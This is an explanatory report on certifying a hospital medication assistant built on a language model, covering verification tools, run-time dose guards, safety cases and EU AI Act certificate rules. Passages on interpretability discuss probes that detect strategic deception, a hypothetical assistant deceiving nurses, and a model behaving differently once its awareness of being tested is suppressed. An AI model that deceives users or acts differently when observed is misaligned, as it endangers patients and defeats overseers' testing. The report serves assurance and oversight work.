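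Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how 13 tools did on networks of many kinds, including these:

| Network | Approximate number of weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers, one of them for medical queries | 4,000 | Every point in a region around a sentence's paraphrases gets the right label |
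| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice is suitable throughout a range of situations |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | Limited sensor errors don't change the estimate too much |
| Small transformers that classify pictures | 68,000 to 76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| VGGNet16, a picture classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them don't change the label |

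The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding an input that violated it in the other 1,182. An aviation applicant could use such proofs for the stability checks in EASA's learning assurance.

A language model with 70 billion weights is about 500 times larger than VGGNet16, the largest network in the competition. Transformers are also hard to verify at any size, so the competition used versions with very few layers. Even when developers train a network to be easy to verify, many of its correct answers can't be proved robust. One such picture classifier got 84% of its test pictures right, but a tool could prove that the answer was right and would survive tiny changes to the picture for only 66% of the test pictures.

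Verification tools have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation, and the winner did so once. An auditor should therefore run two unrelated tools, at least until tools can produce proofs that a separate program can check, which is one of the organisers' long-term goals. Even a correct proof may not cover the deployed system, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while real chips round, as *No Soundness in the Real World* shows (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025).

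### One question at a time

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier without access to the model's internals might have to try them all. A practical proof therefore needs a structured set of inputs, such as questions that follow a fixed template.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by considering one question at a time. The program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible first token. It then repeatedly picks the most probable unfinished answer and works out how it might continue. When an answer is complete, a fixed rule marks it as acceptable or not.

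Suppose the hospital used this on one question about morphine. The acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 97%, the dangerous ones 0.005%, and the unfinished ones 2.995%. The chance of a dangerous answer is therefore between 0.005% and 3%. The hospital's limit of 0.01% falls within that range, so the program would have to keep going.

Wadhwa and colleagues tried this on five models with 4 to 70 billion weights, and it took about two minutes per question on two of their three tasks. They limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens because the number of possibilities grows quickly with length. In a test for toxic language, the unresolved probability still averaged between 21% and 39%, thousands of times more than the hospital's claim allows. The method is more useful for proving that a question is dangerous, since that only requires finding enough bad answers. An auditor would still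 have to sample the questions.

### Guarantees from random noise

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a way to get robustness guarantees for classifiers of any size or design. The system adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and gives the most common answer. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the share of each answer by much.

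If the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the top answer has a probability of at least *p*₁, and every other answer has a probability of at most *p*₂, then no change smaller than

*R* = (*σ*/2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)]

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With *σ* = 0.5, *p*₁ = 0.99 and *p*₂ = 0.01, the values in the bracket are 2.326 and −2.326, so *R* is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. A change of size 1 could take one pixel from black to white, or alter 100 pixels by about a tenth as much each.

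This method rests partly on sampling, because nobody can calculate the two probabilities exactly for a neural network. By the zero-failure rule, an auditor would need 299 noisy copies, all given the same label, to show with 95% confidence that *p*₁ is above 0.99. The noise also makes classification harder. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one version labelled 67% of pictures correctly, but only 49% both correctly and with a guaranteed radius of 0.5.

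The formula applies to any network, but the probabilities have to be measured again for each new one. It also works better for images than for questions about dosing, where a small change is hard to define.

### Keeping a guarantee through an update

A developer could prove in advance that a range of updates is safe, instead of repeating the proof after each one. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving every weight an upper and a lower limit. It uses bound propagation to show that any combination of weights within those limits keeps a minimum accuracy on the original task. The developer can then retrain the model on any data, as long as they reset any weight that ends up outside its limits to the nearest permitted value.

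In principle, this could cover a quantised copy of the hospital's model if rounding kept every weight within its limits and the rest of the arithmetic stayed the same. It couldn't cover a successor with a different design, because the limits apply to one particular set of weights.

So far the method works on small networks and on the last layers of large ones. One experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. In another, models from OpenAI and other companies converted text into numbers, and the method protected only the single layer that used those numbers to detect hate speech. Training on two digit-reading tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to find the limits, while ordinary training took about 16 seconds. The bounds get looser as networks get deeper, so the early layers of a deep network may have almost no room to change.

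The guarantee also depends on a sample of test data, so the paper adds a margin. By its formula, an auditor would need about 150 million questions to support the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000, even with a perfect score. The zero-failure rule would require only 29,956, but the auditor would have to prove that every permitted combination of weights answers all of them safely.

### A guard around the model

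Engineers can also leave a complicated component unproven and limit what it can do, an approach called run-time assurance. The classic version, the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simpler one that engineers consider safe, and a monitor that switches to the simpler one when necessary. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that Simplex was originally meant to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update them safely.

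Aviation already has a standard for this, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which presents run-time assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. That could help with learned software, which can't meet some of the usual objectives. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) assumes that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding architecture to stop this from affecting safety.

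*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a runtime monitor tested on simulated groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks. Before a command takes effect, the monitor checks whether the aircraft would still have a safe way out after following it. If not, the aircraft follows the last escape plan that passed the check. The networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the system provably prevented collisions. The method uses no information about how the networks work inside, so engineers could replace a network without invalidating the proof.

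The hospital could build a similar guard for doses. The assistant would enter each recommendation into a form with fields for the drug, dose, unit, route and timing, and nurses would see only doses from the form. An ordinary program would look up the maximum dose for that drug and patient, and if the recommended dose exceeded it, the nurse would see "ask the pharmacist" instead.

No nurse would see a dose above the listed maximum, whatever the model entered. This would be true of the current model, its quantised version and a successor with a completely different design, which makes it the clearest example of architecture-stable behaviour in this report. Engineers could check the program with the methods they already use for aircraft software.

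*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) applied the same idea to an artificial pancreas, which controls a diabetic patient's insulin. The system also retrains its neural controller during use. EASA wouldn't currently accept this in an aircraft, but it illustrates how a guard can allow the weights to change.

### What a guard can't catch

A guard guarantees only the rule it enforces. Suppose the current model enters a dose above the maximum in 1 in 3,000 requests. In 1 in 25,000, it enters a dose that is below the maximum but dangerous in combination with another drug the patient takes. The guard stops every dose above the maximum, so the assistant meets its limit of 1 in 10,000. If a successor model makes the drug-interaction mistake in 1 in 8,000 requests, the assistant fails, even though the guard still works perfectly. The hospital could add rules for known interactions,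 but the auditor would still need the statistical test to check for other dangerous errors.

The guard also needs accurate data. If a patient's kidneys have failed since the last blood test, the program will look up the wrong maximum dose, much as the Boeing 737 MAX's software acted on readings from a faulty sensor. Asking the pharmacist isn't always safe either, because waiting for one at three in the morning could delay urgent treatment.

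A program can easily compare two doses, but nobody knows how to write a short rule that recognises harms such as false reassurance, manipulation or a useful step towards building a weapon. Wadhwa and colleagues acknowledge that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. For such harms, developers often use another learned model as the guard, which the auditor then has to test on the assistant's real mistakes.

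### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. They use probes, like those for detecting test awareness. They can also train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break the activity down into thousands of "features", some of which match recognisable ideas such as kidney disease.

An auditor could use a kidney-disease feature to find out why the hospital assistant gives the right doses. If suppressing the feature makes the assistant recommend a normal dose to a patient with failing kidneys, the assistant was probably using the information about kidney disease. If nothing changes, it may be arriving at the dose some other way, and the auditor should write more questions about kidney patients. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to extend findings like this from a single input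 to a range of similar inputs.

Even an accurate probe can produce too many false alarms. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a probe's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations. The probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests, though they concluded that it wasn't yet a robust defence. If the hospital assistant deceived a nurse once in 10,000 requests, false alarms would outnumber real cases by about 100 to 1. The same would be true of an automated grader with the same error rates.

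A probe from one model usually can't be used on another, because the same internal position can mean something different in each. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five versions of the small language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting points. Only 1% to 5% of neurons responded consistently to the same inputs across versions. Even on a single model, results can depend on the tool's own random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders from different random starting points on the same part of one Llama model, and only about 30% of the features matched.

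The method itself may carry over better, since Heidari and colleagues' approach worked on all six of their models, with a separate probe for each. For the hospital's successor model, an auditor would have to build a new probe and measure the probe's error rates. The old probe might still work on a quantised copy, since the weights change only slightly, but the auditor would need to check.

For now, auditors can best use interpretability to decide what to test next. If it reveals that the assistant ignores kidney function, the auditor has a good reason to delay the certificate. Finding no fault is much weaker evidence, because the researchers may have looked for the wrong pattern.

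### Hopes for provably safe general systems

Some researchers want to go much further and prove that powerful, general-purpose AI is safe. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI will stay within the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that AI could find the proofs itself. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so people could use a small, trusted program to check proofs from an AI they didn't trust.

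AI is already helping to build verification tools. Two researchers used Claude Code to build a verifier called Vibecheck in two months. It came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 problems in the main track without a recorded error.

But even with better tools, the main problem is that nobody can prove that the specification and the model of the world are right. For example, a proof that every dose is within the hospital's drug table can't show that the table is right. A fuller proof of safety would also need a model of how patients respond to drugs and what nurses do with the system's answers.

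*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty in vehicles and robots. Noisy sensors and incomplete information cause errors in the system's description of the world, so the paper warns against treating that description as unquestionably true. It proposes using large AI models as assistants whose work other components check wherever possible, and reserving formal proofs for the simpler parts.

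Supporters of the proof-based approach can reply that it at least forces developers to write down their assumptions, so other people can challenge them. A cautious model of the world can also allow for many possibilities rather than predict just one. The approach works well for a drug table, which pharmacists can review line by line. Nobody has yet written a comparable description of everything a general-purpose AI might affect, and it isn't clear who could check one.

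## Issuing the certificate and deciding when it lapses

By this stage the auditor of the hospital assistant has trial results, file hashes, logs and a verified dose guard. None of these is enough on its own to support the developer's claim. A hash doesn't measure safety, and a low failure rate means little if the hospital is running a different model. Engineers usually combine such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument of the kind UL 4600 requires for autonomous vehicles.

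### Building the argument

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. Claims are statements that could be true or false, evidence is material such as test results, and arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. The top claim is usually too broad to test directly, so the developer splits it into sub-claims until evidence can support each one.

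Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for autonomous systems, list a few standard argument steps, including substitution, which replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about an equivalent thing. A developer who argues that an assistant is safe on a second chip family because it was safe on the first is using substitution. This step needs a "side claim" that the two are equivalent, and developers who leave it out are hiding the hardest part of the argument.

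For the hospital, the top claim is that each of the four configurations gives a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 in-scope requests on adult wards. A short safety case might look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest reason it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacists recognise dangerous doses | They caught the known dangerous answers mixed into the trial | Real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones | Both pharmacists may have learned from the same outdated guide |
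| Each configuration's rate is below the limit | 30,000 real questions in a 15-day silent trial, with no dangerous answers | Every question is a separate test | Nurses ask about the same patients repeatedly |
| No group of patients faces a much higher rate | No dangerous answers to the 600 trial questions about failing kidneys | 600 questions are enough | They rule out only rates above about 1 in 200 |
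| The guard blocks every dose above the listed maximum | Engineers verified the program | The drug table and patient records are right | A blood test may be out of date |
| The hospital is running one of the four tested configurations | Hashes, logs and recomputed answers | The log is complete | The operator may have left requests out |

### Attacking two of the steps

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, while a rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false. The auditor of the hospital assistant finds one of each.

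The 30,000 questions in the logs concern only 12,000 separate cases, because nurses often ask again about the same patient and drug. At worst, the answers about each case are all right or all wrong together, and the trial supports only the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 4,000. This undermines the second sub-claim but doesn't suggest that the assistant is dangerous. The developer can repair the argument by extending the trial until it includes 29,956 separate cases. At 800 new cases a day, the trial would take 38 days instead of 15.

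The auditor then writes 1,500 new questions about patients with failing kidneys and gets three dangerous answers, or 1 in 500. An assistant with that rate would answer 600 such questions without a mistake about 30% of the time, so the clean trial was not very surprising. Only 2% of requests concern these patients, so dangerous doses for them would add about 1 in 25,000 to the overall rate, and the top claim could still be true. But the sub-claim about groups is false, because kidney patients would face 20 times the permitted rate.

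Retraining the model would change its weights, so the developer would have to start over. It is quicker to exclude patients with poor kidney results. An ordinary program in the harness reads each patient's results and, if they are poor, replaces the assistant's answer with "ask the pharmacist". The answers about everyone else stay the same, so the trial results for them still hold. Excluding the kidney patients leaves the trial about 600 cases short, so it has to run for one more day.

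### The Nimrod aircraft, and whether safety cases work

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, for which its manufacturers had charged several hundred thousand pounds.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009) and returned to them in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Forty per cent of the risks in the Nimrod safety case were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. Very few people at the Nimrods' home base knew that the document existed, and none had helped to write it. The people responsible signed it off during a PowerPoint session.

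The Haddon-Cave Review called the Nimrod's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*). It concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

AI developers could easily make the same assumption. Lee and colleagues give the example of someone who infers that an updated language model is safe because its predecessors ran safely for over a year and it does at least as well on the same benchmarks. They warn that such inductive reasoning can't guarantee future behaviour.

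Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. They were too long, consultants who might never have seen the aircraft had written them, and auditors checked the process instead of the substance. He recommended calling them "risk cases", to remind people to manage risk rather than assume safety. He also recommended making them short and easy to understand, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. According to another of his speeches, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, the government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations.

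He still considers safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson defends them more strongly and complains that a paper by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson gave Nimrod too much weight compared with the benefits other researchers have reported. But Wilkinson agrees with Leveson that nobody has rigorous evidence about whether safety cases work. Major accidents are rare, and it is difficult to prove that a document prevented one.

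With so little evidence, it makes sense to use safety cases but not to treat a well-organised one as proof. For the hospital assistant, the developer should write the case with ward nurses and pharmacists, who know how people use the system in practice. Someone independent should then try to find flaws in the case. Haddon-Cave cites a warning from the safety researcher Tim Kelly that teams too often lack anyone with the skills to challenge the assumptions.

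### Deciding, and who signs

The certifier can accept the case, accept it with limits or refuse it. Here it accepts with limits, because the evidence is good for most patients and bad for a group that the harness can identify. If the three dangerous answers had no obvious pattern, the certifier would have no group to exclude and would have to ask for more evidence or refuse.

The developer, who is responsible for the product, should sign the claim. The certifier should sign the certificate. ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, requires that someone who took no part in the evaluation make the certification decision. The hospital's medical director should sign a separate statement accepting the remaining risk, because even a valid certificate allows some dangerous doses.

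A certifier can also run its own tests rather than rely only on the developer's. BSI (2026), itself a product certifier, cites an AI Act rule under which notified bodies carry out adequate tests themselves where appropriate.

Evidence will sometimes conflict. Suppose the silent trial finds no dangerous answers, but steering the model to suppress its awareness of tests doubles the rate of missing warnings. The certifier shouldn't average the two results. The trial is better evidence about doses on the ward because it took place under nearly real conditions, but the steering result is a reason to check the trial's answers for missing warnings too. If one configuration gives a dangerous dose in its zero-failure test, it fails even if the other three pass, and the certifier can still approve those three.

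All four pass in this example, so the certificate might read:

| Line | Wording |
|---|---|
| 1. System | Hospital medication assistant, harness version 7, including the dose guard and the kidney block |
| 2. Configurations | The current model and its quantised version, each on both chip families; hashes in the annex |
| 3. Conditions | Ward staff at this hospital ask questions in English about medication for adult inpatients |
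| 4. Bound | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of these requests lead to an answer recommending a dose that would probably cause serious harm |
| 5. Confidence | 95% for each configuration, from 29,956 separate cases without a dangerous answer |
| 6. Exclusions | Patients with failing kidneys; follow-up questions, which the silent trial couldn't cover; deliberate misuse |
| 7. Planned changes | Only those in the annex, each with its test and pass mark |
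| 8. Expiry | Six months after issue |
| 9. Suspension | Three confirmed dangerous answers within 30 days, an unexplained mismatch in the logs, or any change outside line 7 |
| 10. Signatures | Developer for the claim, certifier for the decision; the hospital's acceptance of risk is attached |

Six months is short by legal standards. The European Commission's *Article 44* allows a certificate to last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four years for the other high-risk uses listed in the AI Act. The certifier can renew it after a reassessment. In five years, the hospital assistant could go through 300 configurations.

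### Europe's test of substantial modification

A long validity period is less worrying if important changes end the certificate early. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, meaning an unforeseen change that affects its compliance or intended purpose. The rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, applies even if the changed system stays with the organisation already using it.

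The idea of a substantial change comes from ordinary product law. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) summarises the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a change is substantial if it takes the product outside its original risk assessment, creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and so calls for new protective measures. The guide doesn't require manufacturers to repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. Recital 128, part of the AI Act's explanatory text, gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example, so a change can be substantial without altering the model.

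The Act allows for changes that the provider determined in advance. Article 43(4) states this explicitly for systems that keep learning after release, as long as the provider described the changes in its technical documentation. The hospital assistant's weights are frozen, but the Act's definition of substantial modification also excludes foreseen changes to frozen systems.

Schnurr calls the breadth of the initial assessment a "strategic choice" for developers. The rule would mean very little if the statement "we may replace the model with a better one" counted as foreseeing the successor. A certifier should accept a planned change only if the plan includes a test and a pass mark, as the FDA's change control plans do. When Schnurr wrote in June, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on where to draw the line.

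Changes outside a certified system can affect how well it works, and they are easy to overlook. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarms. The first system's supplier makes a planned update, which isn't a substantial modification. The update slightly changes what the scores mean, so the alarms may get worse although their own software is unchanged. The medication assistant would have the same problem if the laboratory changed how it reports kidney function, so its certificate should list the systems it depends on.

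Under the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. If a ward manager rewrote the assistant's instructions, the hospital could accidentally become responsible for getting the new version assessed.

### Three classes of change

The legal test determines whether a new conformity assessment is necessary, but the certifier must also decide which evidence to collect again. A targeted retest repeats only the steps of the safety case that the change could affect, and results in a supplement to the existing certificate. For a new certificate, the developer must argue the whole case again, although some of the old evidence may still be usable.

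| Change to the hospital assistant | Class | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Switching between the two certified chip families, or to the certified quantised version | No retest | Compare hashes and log the switch |
| A third chip family or new serving software | Targeted retest | Screen for missing warnings, then the full dose test through the live service |
| A new quantised copy of the current model | Targeted retest | The same, plus a test of refusals if it uses 4-bit weights |
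| A new release of the harness | Targeted retest | Screen, then the full dose test |
| The successor model | New certificate | New questions, a new search for attacks, a new silent trial and a revised safety case |
| Use on children's wards | New certificate | New operating conditions, new questions and a new definition of a dangerous dose |

The chip change and the quantised version need little extra work to certify only because the developer submitted them at the start. The dose guard's verification and the pharmacists' grading rules would still apply to the successor, but its failure rate would have to be measured again.

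The developer shouldn't classify changes alone, because it saves money whenever it chooses "no retest". Prighter's *Recital 41* reproduces sensible advice from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a separate law on the security of digital products. Under that advice, a manufacturer with an outside assessor should report any change that might lead to a substantial modification. The assessor can then judge the doubtful cases.

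Small changes can also add up. Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but worries about the extra work and wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple and Microsoft, which would benefit from a narrow rule. The screen already does much of this checking for the hospital, because it compares each release with the originally certified configuration.

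### Keeping the safety case up to date

Lee and colleagues offer a template for systems that keep changing, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. Its top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe" after a particular update. The developer supports this with four things:

- a formal procedure for controlling changes;
- a comparison with the previous version, or with another system, on safety benchmarks;
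- live safety indicators that stay within limits fixed in advance;
- a record of who checked and approved the revised case.

The comparison is the weak point, because the pattern requires only "no statistically significant degradation", which a developer can meet by running a small test. The hospital could replace the comparison with the screen and the full dose test, and keep the rest of the pattern.

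The paper has a better rule elsewhere, a non-inferiority margin, but misapplies it in its worked example. In the example, GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. On 200 invented bids, the AI and a human were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The paper compares the 2.8% with its 5% limit, when it should compare the difference between the two rates. A margin of 5 percentage points would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%. The example also involves no update, so it doesn't test the continuous-evolution pattern.

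### Watching the assistant in use

Reading a random sample of answers is a slow way to find dangerous doses. If pharmacists read 100 answers a day from an assistant whose error rates are at the permitted limits, they would find a dangerous dose about every 100 days. But they would find a missing warning about once a day, so they could tell within weeks if that rate doubled. To find dangerous doses, the hospital has to rely mainly on nurses and pharmacists reporting every one they notice.

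The suspension rule in the specimen certificate depends on those reports. An assistant at the limit would give about six dangerous answers in 30 days, while one with a tenth of that rate would usually give one or none. If staff reported every dangerous answer, suspending after three reports would suspend the assistant at the limit 94% of the time in any 30-day period, and the better one about 2% of the time. If staff reported only a third of them, the rule would suspend the assistant at the limit just 32% of the time. The hospital should therefore make reporting easy and investigate each report as it arrives.

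The legal deadlines for reporting a serious incident are too long for the hospital. Under the AI Act, providers will have to report one within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if someone has died, and European device law sets the same limits. The assistant would answer another 30,000 questions in 15 days. The certificate should require the hospital to tell the developer and the certifier the day it learns of an incident, so that an investigator can rerun the answer from the log.

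Under the July amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), some incident reports go to the European Commission's AI Office when one company makes both the model and the system. Medical devices are an exception, so reports about the hospital assistant would go to national authorities if it counted as a medical device. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plans that providers of high-risk systems must write.

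Under *Article 44 Certificates*, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, in proportion to the problem, unless the provider fixes the fault within a deadline the body sets. Suspension suits a fault that the developer can probably find and fix, while withdrawal suits a problem that undermines the safety case, such as evidence that the developer falsified the log. If only the quantised version is faulty, the certifier can suspend that configuration and leave the others in use.

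A certificate can also lapse because of the certifier. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, when a notified body's designation changes, the responsible authority has to assess the effect on the certificates that body issued and may require it to suspend or withdraw some of them. The hospital therefore needs a way to work without the assistant at short notice, such as a pharmacist on call at night.

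### Certificates that go stale

The strongest practical objection to certification is that it is too slow. With ten harness updates a year, a new version arrives about every 36 days, but the silent trial alone takes 39. If every update went live as soon as it was ready, each version would be out of date before the auditor finished testing it.

The hospital can avoid this by keeping the certified version in use while the auditor tests the next one, and by accepting three or four releases a year. Improvements would then arrive months later. For urgent faults, the certificate could let the hospital immediately block more answers and send those questions to a pharmacist, while all other changes wait for testing. Blocking answers can't produce a new dangerous dose, but it could delay treatment if the hospital did it too freely.

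Others would rather reassess systems continuously. Lee and colleagues propose three linked tools: a builder that updates the safety case after each round of testing, a validator that government bodies or accredited outsiders use to check it, and a registry that stores the approved versions. The registry would help the hospital most, because its purchasing officer could look up whether a certificate was still valid instead of trusting a document from last spring.

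Automation would also make retesting cheaper, and live indicators can reveal a sudden fault within hours, which an annual audit can't. But an automated system checks only what somebody thought to measure. If nurses stop reporting errors, the indicator for dangerous doses will improve, and a self-updating safety case will record this as an improvement in safety. Haddon-Cave's complaint about "paper safety" would apply equally to automated safety cases.

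The hospital could reasonably let automated checks suspend the assistant's certificate but require a person to extend it. If a check suspends it by mistake, nurses have to phone the pharmacist until someone corrects the error, whereas a mistaken extension could keep a dangerous version in use on every ward until enough people notice the overdoses.
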